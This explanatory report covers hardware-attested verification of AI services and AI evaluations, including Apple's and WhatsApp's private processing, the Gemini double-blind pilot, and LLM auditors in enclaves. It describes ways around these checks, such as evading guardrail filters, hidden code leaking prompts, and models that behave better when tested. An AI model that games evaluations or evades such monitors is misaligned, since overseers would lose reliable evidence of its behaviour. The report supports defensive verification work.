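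WhatsApp's log gives weaker protection against the company that keeps it. The network company Cloudflare timestamps, numbers and signs each entry, and the phone checks the signature, but Meta notes that this is a simple log and not a Merkle tree. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a pre-release review of WhatsApp's design by the security company Trail of Bits, lists the reliance on one honest party to run the log among its findings. Still, Cloudflare is a separate company, so Meta could not add a secret entry without its help.

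A log entry is only a hash of the software, so researchers also need the software itself. Apple promises to publish it within 90 days of the entry, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. A malicious release could therefore serve users for up to three months before any outsider could inspect it. Meta may also delay publication, typically by up to 90 days, when a release contains security fixes that it has agreed to keep confidential.

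An append-only log also keeps releases that are later found to have security flaws, and a company could go back to one of them. Meta therefore gives entries an expiry date, weeks ahead for the basic system image and months ahead for models. It also publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours.

### What reproducible builds add

For every PCC release, Apple publishes the machine code that the servers run, and since October 2024 it has offered tools that let anyone install and test the software on a Mac. But finding hidden behaviour in machine code is slow and requires expertise. Source code is much easier to read, though a company could publish harmless source code and run something else. A reproducible build rules this out, because anyone can compile the published source and compare the result's hash with the one in the log.

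None of the big services quite offers this. Apple publishes source code only for some security-critical parts. The full audit report on WhatsApp's service, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), found that outsiders could not rebuild the server images from public sources, and rated the problem as high in severity. Gloria Z describes a common substitute, in which an outside build service such as GitHub Actions compiles the source and signs a statement that links it to the binary. This takes less work, but users then have to trust the build service.

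### Keeping one user away from a bad machine

The log protects against altered software, but not against someone who physically breaks into a single server and extracts its keys, because that server's reports still look correct. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might manage this and tries to stop the attacker from choosing whose requests reach that server.

The phone uses a protocol called Oblivious HTTP to send its request through a relay run by a company other than Apple. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address. To show that the request comes from a legitimate customer, the phone attaches a single-use token with a blind signature, which Apple made without seeing the token and so cannot connect to a person. The load balancer then picks the short list of servers without receiving the user's identity.

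Apple has not published the size of that list, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose PCC had 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request to 10 of them at random. An attacker who held one server's keys could decrypt at most one per cent of requests. To have an even chance of decrypting one particular request, the attacker would need the keys of about 67 servers. The protection weakens as a person sends more requests. Someone who sent 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of encrypting at least one to the compromised server. The attacker still could not pick that person out in advance, although the text of a prompt may reveal who wrote it.

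All this depends on the relay's operator staying independent of the AI company. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, two network companies, Fastly and Cloudflare, run Apple's relay. If they colluded with Apple, together they could identify a user and steer the request to a compromised server. A company could also give one user a unique encryption key for the relay protocol and then recognize every request encrypted to it. Hess and colleagues found that key changes in WhatsApp's system could expose users. Meta fixed this, and Fastly now distributes the keys. In Google's system, the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) found timing differences in the relay that might identify users under particular conditions, though it rated the flaw hard to exploit.

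Some WhatsApp features use the relay only while choosing a server. After that, the phone may connect to the server directly, and Meta may see the phone's IP address. In that case, Meta relies on random server selection, limits on retries and a minimum number of servers to choose from.

Apple also tries to keep compromised servers out of PCC. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server arrives. In June 2026 Apple began to extend PCC to Google's data centres, where it cannot rely on its own chips and buildings. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation must also rely on at least two independent vendors, so a forger would have to defeat both. Apple planned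 to phase in these protections over the summer.

### What the WhatsApp audit found

In February 2025, Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing WhatsApp's system, with full access to the source code. They found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing. But they reported 28 issues, eight of them high in severity, and several would have let a malicious insider get around the protection while the phone still received a valid report.

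Two of the worst problems involved things that the measurement left out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the server read a file of settings after the chip had taken the measurement. An insider could have added a setting that made the server load extra code, for instance to copy every message to another machine, without changing the measurement. The server now treats the file as untrusted, restricting what the settings may contain and rejecting dangerous ones, so the file can remain outside the measurement.

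The measurement also omitted the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system at start-up. The hypervisor, which Meta controls, could have used them to describe fake devices with access to protected memory and then read messages or keys through those devices. Meta installed a new bootloader that checks the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, another provider of private AI, includes its settings in the measurement. The chip measures the start-up command, in which Tinfoil commits to its configuration file. A small program, also measured, runs first and enforces the settings in that file. It then collects attestations from the graphics chips and adds the results to the signed report.

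WhatsApp's system also lacked two standard attestation safeguards. The attestation report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its report and keys on a fake server indefinitely. The phone also accepted the version number reported by the firmware instead of checking AMD's signed certificate. Meta fixed both flaws before launch. The phone also accepted any genuine AMD chip. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, an attacker could therefore have broken into a chip somewhere else and used it to impersonate the service.

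By the final review, Meta had fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four and chosen to leave eight minor ones. Two of the partial fixes concerned high-severity issues. Judging by the fixes that Hess and colleagues list, those two must be among three problems: the acceptance of any AMD chip, missing checks on the NVIDIA chips, and images that outsiders cannot rebuild. The October 2026 white paper describes remedies for the first two. The log now includes the identities of authorized machines, and a server shuts down if its NVIDIA chip fails attestation. On the third, Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge in April 2026.

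The auditors did not try physical attacks or examine Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's monitoring of the log or the chip makers' firmware. The audit is nonetheless useful evidence for treaty designers, because Meta left these gaps even though it wanted the system to pass and gave the reviewers everything they asked to see. A government with something to hide would look for such gaps and not disclose them.

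### An auditor in the user's place

Gloria Z argues that an auditor could use the same check as the user's device. A third party can request an attestation and review the published code without seeing anyone's data, and a company could let a treaty auditor do this for all its deployments. The agreed code could also pass every prompt through a safety filter or add a summary of each workload to a tamper-evident log, and the attestation would show that the server had loaded that code. Customers who want privacy already pay for most of this technology, so governments would have less to impose.

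The argument holds up well for a single server. Anonymous routing helps, because the company cannot distinguish an auditor who connects as an ordinary customer from anyone else, so it cannot reserve a clean server for inspections. The auditor would want to write its own checking software, because Apple and Meta write the software that checks the servers from users' phones. WhatsApp makes this easier by letting users export an optional report with the server's attestation, AMD's certificates and Cloudflare's signature, which someone else can check on another computer.

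But users and auditors want to know different things. A user wants to know whether anyone else can read the prompt, and reviewers can do much to answer that by looking for ways data can leave the server. Even for this question, a valid attestation is not enough. WhatsApp's optional web search sends up to five queries per prompt, each of up to 100 characters, out of the protected area in plain text, and the attestation stays valid because the published program is designed to send them.

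An auditor checking whether the service obeys a rule, such as refusing certain kinds of request, needs to know how its code and model behave on every kind of input. Companies keep some of the necessary material secret. Meta logs hashes of its models and system prompts (a model's standing instructions) but does not release the models or prompts, so an auditor could see that the model had changed but not whether the new one follows the rule. Gloria Z leaves open whether anyone can judge such software properly while its model and other proprietary parts stay hidden.

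### Proving that a safety filter ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to answer a narrower question, whether a particular safety filter, or guardrail, ran on a given response. The filter is public, but the developer's AI agent (a model that can use tools and act for its user) stays secret.

A wrapper program f contains the guardrail g and handles everything that goes into or comes out of the agent. The TEE measures f when it starts, and f then loads the private agent A as secret data. For a prompt x, the guarded agent produces the response

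r = g(x, A),

and the TEE signs a report with the measurement of f and the commitment d = H(x, r). The user works out the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the prompt and response, and compares both values with the report. Since the measurement does not cover the agent, the developer can change it without affecting the check.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered a line of the filter in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and the user's check detected every change. Hashes and signatures should detect all such changes, so the results mainly show that the software works as designed.

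Filtering and answering took 25 to 38 per cent longer with the TEE than without it, and Jin and colleagues report an average of 34 per cent. In one test the mean response time rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. The attestation report added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Times varied widely between runs. The language models ran on outside services, so these figures don't include the time that protecting a model would add. Renting the machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole program in memory.

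Jin and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of safety. One of their filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in their test. The filter has to be public, so a dishonest developer can practise on a copy until harmful answers get through. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the filter, so they suggest that developers load only text prompts there. The user also has to trust Amazon to measure the program correctly.

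### Machines that no user contacts

A proof of this kind covers only the response that comes with it, so the developer could run a second copy of the agent without the filter and serve other customers from it. PCC users need not worry about other machines, because a user's phone sends the prompt only to servers it has checked. Other machines are an auditor's main concern, and attestation alone does not reveal undeclared ones. The two governments' limit applies to training, where there are no users to check the servers. Apple's ledger lists only the Google hardware that belongs to PCC, not the rest of the hardware in Google's data centres.

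The privacy features also remove evidence that an auditor would want. PCC deletes prompts after answering them and exports only a few approved measurements. Its public log records which software Apple released, but not which servers ran it or how much they computed, so a government could not use the log to find out what workloads ran in a past month. Gloria Z's tamper-evident summaries would provide this record, but only for machines that run the agreed code.

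These services also face a different opponent. Meta does not try to defend against collusion with its hardware vendors. But, as Gloria Z notes, anyone with access to a vendor's certifying keys could produce valid reports for any program without owning a chip. Apple's rule of two independent vendors makes this harder, but it would not reassure the Chinese government, because the suppliers Apple names (Intel, NVIDIA and Google) are all American. Companies also have little commercial reason to defend against states.

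In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of tools. Of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, 15 rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially, but none is adequate if a capable state runs the model. Ansari made the readiness ratings alone. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed with five and rated the other two more cautiously.

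## AI evaluations run in protected hardware: Attestable Audits and the 2026 Gemini pilot

An auditor cannot tell from a service's code how its model will answer a request for help with a nerve agent, so it has to put such requests to the model and grade the answers. The developer will not hand over the model's weights for this testing, because they are expensive to produce and easy to copy. The auditor also keeps its questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to handle those questions well without improving it in other ways.

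The evaluator usually takes the risk of sending its questions to the developer's servers, under a contract that forbids the developer to keep them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Google and its partners, that the questions may still enter training data by accident. They cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of the 31 models they tested. An evaluator that has the model's weights can instead run the tests on its own machines. This works for models that anyone can download, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outsider the weights of a frontier model to keep a benchmark secret.

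*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on outside access has focused on the developer's security and neglected the evaluator's privacy, which makes it hard to trust an evaluation's independence or results. Governments have another reason to keep their questions secret, because a set of questions about nerve agents would show a rival what their experts know and what they fear.

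A TEE, also called an enclave, can hold both secrets. The developer sends in the weights, the evaluator sends in the questions, and only the result comes out. Trask and colleagues explain this with a standard puzzle about two millionaires who want to learn who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short program that accepts two balances, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and check the attestation before they send their balances. An AI evaluation is harder to set up because the model and the test each come with code that its owner may also want to hide.

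### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, University of Cambridge, June 2025) describes a protocol that covers both the test and the model's later use. An auditor and a regulator first agree on the audit code AC and the test data AD, which the developer never sees. The protocol then uses a new enclave for each of three stages. Each enclave generates and attests to its own key pair, and the parties encrypt their uploads with its public key.

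1. The developer prepares the model. The full model M may be too large for the enclave that will run the audit, so a first enclave makes a smaller version, M_q, by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). It returns M_q to the developer in encrypted form and publishes a signed statement of both hashes in a transparency log.
2. The auditor tests it. The developer uploads M_q to a second enclave, and the auditor uploads AC and AD. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, a closed-off area where faulty or malicious code cannot tamper with the rest of the system. The code produces a single overall result R, such as the percentage of harmful answers. The enclave publishes R with an attestation and shuts down.
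3. A user asks a question. A third enclave downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own attestation. The developer uploads M, and the enclave stops if the hash is wrong. The user then sends an encrypted prompt p and receives the answer x with a signed record.

The three signed statements are

S₁ = Sign(H(M), H(M_q))

S₂ = Sign(H(M_q), H(AC + AD), R)

S₃ = Sign(H(M), p, x, R).

A user who holds S₃ can look up S₁ and S₂ in the log and follow the hashes from the answer back to the audit. In the paper's pseudocode, the second-stage attestation covers only the two hashes, although the text says it also covers R. An implementer would have to add R, because otherwise someone could publish a false score beside a genuine attestation.

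Secret audit code with access to the developer's weights might leak them. The audit releases only a single result, which limits how much can leak each time. A percentage with two decimal places has about 10,000 possible values, so it can carry about 13 bits, whereas the weights in the Cambridge prototype take up about 32 billion bits. An auditor could repeat the audit, but would need more than two billion rounds to extract all the weights.

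Users can also keep the signed record of an answer and show it to a regulator if the answer reveals a fault that the audit missed. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident, to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The hash check would also catch an honest mistake, such as deploying the wrong version. Each user session gets a fresh enclave so no earlier prompt can remain in memory. In the prototype, copying a model into an enclave took up to two minutes, so a busy service would have to keep some enclaves preloaded.

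The first stage is the weakest. S₁ proves that M_q came from M, but the user talks to M, and the two may behave differently. Schnabl and colleagues compared versions of one model at 2, 4 and 8 bits per weight and counted 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies to 500 prompts. That is reassuring about an honest developer's model, but a dishonest developer could look for weights that behave better after rounding than before. An enclave large enough for the full model would remove this problem.

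### What the 2025 prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the model had to run on ordinary processors (CPUs) without a GPU. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, at 4 bits per weight. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which test general knowledge (MMLU), summarizing (XSum) and responses to toxic or manipulative messages (ToxicChat). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on CPUs without an enclave and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. Speeds are in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

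| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of a CPU and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure agrees with the table, but the second compares the plain CPU with the GPU ($2.61 to $0.12). The enclave actually cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it ran without one. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10 per cent slower than the unprotected machine, but it cost twice as much per hour because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent an eight-core machine to give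 the enclave four cores.

The enclave does not seem to have distorted the test results. The three CPU set-ups ran the same model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences between their scores to random sampling. They attribute the larger gap in accuracy between CPU and GPU to the 4-bit weights and a smaller context window (the amount of text the model can process at once). The enclave produced 12 toxic replies and the GPU 13. Schnabl and colleagues expected that an enclave with a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times. Such hardware was already on the market.

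### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit founded in 2017, had tried a protected GPU the year before. Its open-source software, PySyft, coordinates two organizations that share an enclave. It takes in each side's code and data, shows the code to the other side for approval, and runs the code only when both have agreed.

In the 2024 trial, OpenMined worked with the developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that used stand-ins for the real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old and public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. They ran the test on an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Most of that time went to reaching agreement, while transferring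 files, running the computation and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The test was too small to show what a full evaluation would require.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described PySyft's use with enclaves as still limited to a small language model and called for large efficiency gains before anyone could use such methods on frontier models. In March, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to work with OpenMined on research into evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the work will inform voluntary standards.

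On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lightest of a family that Google released in 2025, though the partners call it "frontier-class". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it first, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it separately. The technical report describes a machine with a single H100.

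### How the pilot worked

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure as follows.

1. One side rents a cloud machine with a protected GPU and starts PySyft on it. This side can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides ask the machine for an attestation and check it.
3. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its model or test, which the other can use to write and try out its own code.
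4. Each side uploads its real code and data.
5. Each side reads the other's code, with any secret passages blacked out, and approves it.
6. The machine runs the approved code and sends the results to the recipients chosen beforehand.

Step 5 is the main advance on the millionaires' program, which both parties could read in full. Trask and colleagues reason that even secret code consists of basic operations that are not secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out passages use only operations on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. The evaluator can then accept the passages without reading them. A determined developer might still leak a few bits about the questions by varying how long the hidden code runs, which the machine's operator can observe.

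For the first test, the benchmark organization MLCommons supplied prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, its safety benchmark. Data providers had written these prompts under non-disclosure agreements, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff graded. Singapore's institute brought its own prompts, written to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

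Google supplied the weights, the cloud machine and the software that runs the model. The machine combined a processor protected by Intel's TDX with the H100. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

### Code that the evaluator could not check

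The evidence for that last claim is weaker than the full procedure would provide, because the pilot left out part of step 5. Gemini's software contains proprietary operations that are not on any public list, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering. Some of the code that handled AVERI's prompts therefore went through neither inspection nor syft-restrict, which AVERI knew and accepted.

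As with WhatsApp's web searches, the attestation would have stayed valid even if Google's code had copied each prompt to another server. The enclave could block this by cutting off the model's network access. Gemini's software communicated with the other programs through a channel inside the machine. Trask and colleagues say that enclave software should limit outgoing messages, but they do not explain how the pilot enforced such limits on the Gemini code.

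AVERI also could not rebuild all the software beneath the model. Reproducible builds are one of the three things Trask and colleagues' method relies on, but Google's builds of the enclave's operating system use private signing keys as inputs, so no outsider can produce an identical copy. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. That is more than WhatsApp's service offered when Trail of Bits reviewed it, but an evaluator still has to trust that Google built each release from the published source.

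Neither fault suggests that Google read the prompts, and it would have had little to gain from cheating in a widely publicized test of a minor model. But the method was meant to replace promises with evidence, and it still relied on a promise about the model's own code.

### Google as host

Google owned both the model and the machine meant to hide the prompts from Google. The partners answer that enclaves are designed for this situation. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* describes Confidential Space, the product used in the pilot, as isolating code and data even from the cloud provider. Trask and colleagues add that the protection fails only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. Google did not make the Intel processor or the NVIDIA GPU, so by this argument it could not have read the prompts without a chipmaker's help.

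The argument requires the evaluator to check the manufacturers' signatures itself. In the pilot, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. In the terms of *RFC 9334*, AVERI was a relying party that used a verifier run by the company under test. A dishonest Google could have approved a machine with its protections switched off, without any help from Intel or NVIDIA. An evaluator could avoid relying on Google's approval by checking the chips' evidence with its own software.

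Physical access is harder to protect against. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider who inspected the memory or the disk would find only encrypted data. That is true of simple inspection, but it may not hold for the laboratory attacks on NVIDIA chips that Tee and Happel describe. In the pilot, a single machine received the whole test, so one successful attack would have been enough to expose it.

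The 2024 trial used Microsoft's cloud, which neither side owned. A neutral host cannot favour the developer, but using one would require Google to send its weights to a competitor's data centre and rely on the same protections that AVERI relied on in the pilot. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon both made the protected hardware and ran the cloud, so the argument about collusion did not apply.

Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on hardware from several vendors and letting each reader of the results choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also makes leaks more likely, because every machine receives the weights and the questions, and one broken enclave is enough to expose them. The trade-off would be severe for rival states, because each might believe only a result from its own chips, and the developer's government would have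 to allow the weights onto the other side's hardware to provide that result.

The partners' independence from one another is also limited. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, Andrew Trask lists both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined lists Google among its early funders. But staff of AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute are also co-authors, so the evaluators share responsibility for the report's account of the pilot's faults.

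### From a protected test to a trusted score

Neither the technical report nor Isaac and colleagues report how long the tests took or how the model scored, so the pilot provides no evidence about how safe Gemini is. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. They say legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than the hardware does. The pilot is still good evidence that organizations with real secrets can agree to a test of this kind.

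Readers of a published score would still have had to trust AVERI, because its staff graded the answers outside the enclave. An attestation could prove which answers the model gave, but not that the staff graded them fairly. Schnabl and colleagues avoid this problem by having the audit code compute the score inside the enclave. This works for multiple-choice questions, and a second model can grade simple cases of toxicity, but some judgements about dangerous advice may need a human expert.

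The Gemini pilot also had no equivalent of the Cambridge protocol's third stage. The technical report describes no step that would link the tested weights to the model Google's customers use, so a developer could submit a more cautious version for testing. An evaluator could avoid this problem by testing the public service under a false name, but the developer would then see the questions. A hash check in every user's session would let customers confirm that they are using the tested weights. It would not help if the model can recognize a test and behave better during it, since the same weights produce both behaviours.

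Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models during tests of their hacking skills. They write that if a model altered its weights or its sandbox, the measurement would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. Ordinary attestation covers only what the machine loaded, so this safeguard would also need software that keeps measuring and can stop the machine.

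Larger models are the next practical obstacle. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per weight, more than six times what the H100 in the pilot has. The partners plan to spread the work over many protected machines with encrypted links between them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between GPUs in a larger cluster could leak information about the model.

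Some evaluators want to look inside the model as well as read its answers. Tinfoil (2026) describes a design by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, that would let an auditor record a model's internal activity in an enclave and steer that activity to see how the answers change. The design restricts and monitors what the auditor can take out. These controls would matter more than in an ordinary test, because internal readings can reveal much more about the weights than a single score can.

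Both sides have to approve the code before the enclave runs it. That works well for a fixed list of questions, since the approved code can send a thousand prompts as easily as ten. But an auditor who wants to investigate a strange answer with a new kind of test has to submit new code and wait for another review. In the 2024 trial, agreement took about 27 minutes with everyone already on the call.

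## A language model as auditor: the auditor-in-a-box prototype

A human auditor in the building could follow up a strange answer by opening another file, without getting new code approved. Parties with secrets from each other sometimes appoint an accountant or inspector they both trust to read everything and report only a conclusion. But rival governments may not find anyone they both trust, and anyone they choose will remember what the files contained.

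Cryptographers have tried to do without a trusted intermediary since 1982, when Andrew Yao posed the millionaires' problem. In secure multi-party computation, the parties exchange scrambled data and learn the result of a calculation without learning each other's inputs. They need no trusted machine, but they have to write the question as a circuit of elementary logical operations. They can do this for a question such as whether a total is above a limit, but not for whether engineers' notes describe a training run that is missing from the log. A language model can answer that kind of question, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that running one under this kind of encryption takes hundreds of seconds per token.

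*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model as the trusted third party. In its Trusted Capable Model Environment, the parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the inputs and outputs. Two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth could load an open model with a prompt asking which of two numbers is bigger, enter their figures as 32-bit integers, and allow only "first" or "second" as output. A regulator could use the same arrangement to find out whether a company stores passwords unencrypted. The model would read the company's code and databases and could output only yes or no. The model must keep nothing between sessions, and both parties must be able to check the rules on what flows in and out.

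This guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one, because nobody can prove that a model will interpret a loosely worded prompt as both sides intended. Models can also fail at exact tasks. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check whether colourings of a thousand random graphs followed a simple rule. It was right 35 per cent of the time and recognized only 14 per cent of the valid colourings. It did better at writing a program to check them. Later models are far stronger, but it still makes sense to use ordinary code for exact questions, such as whether the operations in a log exceed a limit.

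### A plan that both sides sign

The auditor-in-a-box, a 2026 prototype, combines the two. Its developers run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) alongside ordinary code in a TEE hosted by Tinfoil, and have published the software. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) presents the protocol and its main intended use. AI labs scan customers' chats for misuse, but customers cannot check what a lab is looking for. By changing a few words in its instructions, a lab could make a system built to find weapons recipes search for political opinions instead.

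The lab is the outside party asking the question, and the customer owns the private records, even though the lab stores them. Both sign a document called a Plan, which fixes the inputs, every processing step and the permitted outputs. Some steps are short programs whose exact text both sides sign. For other steps, the Plan specifies a particular model and the instructions it must follow.

1. The software in the TEE creates a key pair and publishes the public key with an attestation. After a restart, only the same software on the same chip can recover the private key.
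2. The lab encrypts each chat to that key and keeps only the encrypted copy.
3. When the lab has a question, it submits the question, the Plan and the encrypted chats. The TEE decrypts the chats internally.
4. An input filter compares the question with the agreed scope. The software rejects a question outside the scope without running it.
5. The model applies an accepted question to the chats.
6. An output filter checks the result and releases only what the Plan allows.

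An uneditable log records signatures, submissions, verdicts and appeals, but not the questions or the chats. The lab can't widen the scope without a new signature from the customer.

In the demonstration, a user uploads a batch of chats, and the lab may learn only what share is about work and what share is personal. The model sorts the chats, a program counts them, and the lab receives only the totals. The program also searches the output for personal details and applies a minimum group size of three, so that a total cannot describe a single chat.

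The developers warn that the demonstration is not secure enough for real data. Anyone can sign in as either party and see what both have submitted, and a restart may erase everything. Nobody with a motive to break the system has tried yet. A finished version would still depend on the TEE, whose weaknesses would matter much more if the parties were the United States and China than if they were two people who both trust Amazon. The model may also lack information it needs, such as how a lab's scheduling software assigns work to chips.

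The two sides negotiate a Plan much like a contract, with one drafting and the other editing. But they also have to predict how a model will apply the wording to data that only one of them has seen. The developers are building tools that let both sides try a draft on sample data first.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a commercial service with a similar aim, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across a customer's related requests. OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert but not the text, and customers can choose to share evidence if they appeal. The announcement doesn't describe customers having to sign a document like the Plan.

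### What short answers can reveal

If each answer can take one of m values, then q answers reveal at most

q · log₂ m

bits. One yes or no therefore reveals at most one bit, whatever happens inside the TEE. But 20 of them can distinguish 2²⁰ cases, or 1,048,576. A verifier who wants to know the exact size of a secret training run can ask whether it used more than half of the largest plausible amount, then ask about the middle of the remaining range, and so on. After 20 questions, the verifier knows the figure to within about a millionth of that range. The parties therefore need a budget for the number of questions as well as a limit on each answer.

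The minimum group size in the demonstration has a similar weakness. If the lab receives totals for 50 chats and later for the same 50 plus one more, it can compare the totals to learn whether the new chat was about work. A budget would limit such comparisons, but a single answer could still be harmful. For example, one bit is enough to reveal whether a cluster trained a particular weapons model, which may be the secret the prover most wants to keep.

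Longer answers are harder to control. Duddu and He ran three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each on an H100 in protected mode, and found that adversarial questions could still get the models to reveal secrets in their answers. They then retrained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites any that reveals a secret. They report negligible leakage afterward and a loss of less than six percentage points on general tests. But the data's owner has to mark in advance what is secret, and the method sets no fixed upper limit on leakage like the one for yes-or-no answers.

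The time a model takes can also reveal the length of its answer, so Duddu and He pad every answer to the same length. They also hide the question from whoever runs the server, who might otherwise guess it from which records the model opens. For database searches, their system reads every record in the same order whatever the question. This would suit a verifier who does not want the prover to know what it suspects, but the model has to read the whole database each time.

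### Agentic Witnessing

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tests an auditor that chooses for itself what to read. Rowstron works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. The auditor is an AI agent in a TEE. The prover keeps the records on its own machine, where the auditor can list, read and search files. The verifier runs another agent, which breaks a broad question into smaller ones and uses each answer to choose the next. The auditor can answer only true, false, unsure or error, and a fixed filter blocks anything else.

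Before the audit starts, the prover hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so it cannot alter a file after seeing what the auditor is looking for. Each request qᵢ from the auditor and each reply aᵢ from the prover then extends a chain of hashes:

t₀ = H(F ‖ T)

tᵢ = H(tᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ)

F is the hash of the file list, and T is a signed ticket with the session's limits. Both sides sign the chain as it grows, which commits them to a record of exactly what the auditor read before each verdict. The prover serves every file and later receives the full transcript, so this design does not hide the verifier's questions from the prover.

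Each answer is one of four options and so carries at most two bits, which means a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key. That is true of one session, but a verifier who could open a new session every week could extract the whole key in four weeks. The parties would need to limit the total number of bits revealed across all sessions.

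Rowstron took 21 computer science papers whose code is public and treated the code as secret. The first two questions were whether the code implements what the paper describes and whether there is good evidence that it produced the paper's results. When given the right papers, the system answered yes to 37 of these 42 questions. Rowstron checked the other five answers, and they appeared to be correct. When given a wrong paper for each codebase, the system answered no all 42 times.

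The system was less consistent on matters of judgement. Three more questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. None of them concerns the paper, so the answers should not have depended on which paper the verifier supplied. Yet 18 of the 63 answers (29 per cent) changed between the two runs. Rowstron gives the figure as less than 20 per cent, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. In one case the system judged a codebase complete and tested, although Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access, found that its source files contained no working logic.

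A question such as "Do these records suggest undeclared training?" also calls for judgement, so a verifier should expect similar inconsistency. The auditor could answer each question several times inside the TEE and release only the majority answer. This would take longer but reveal no extra bits.

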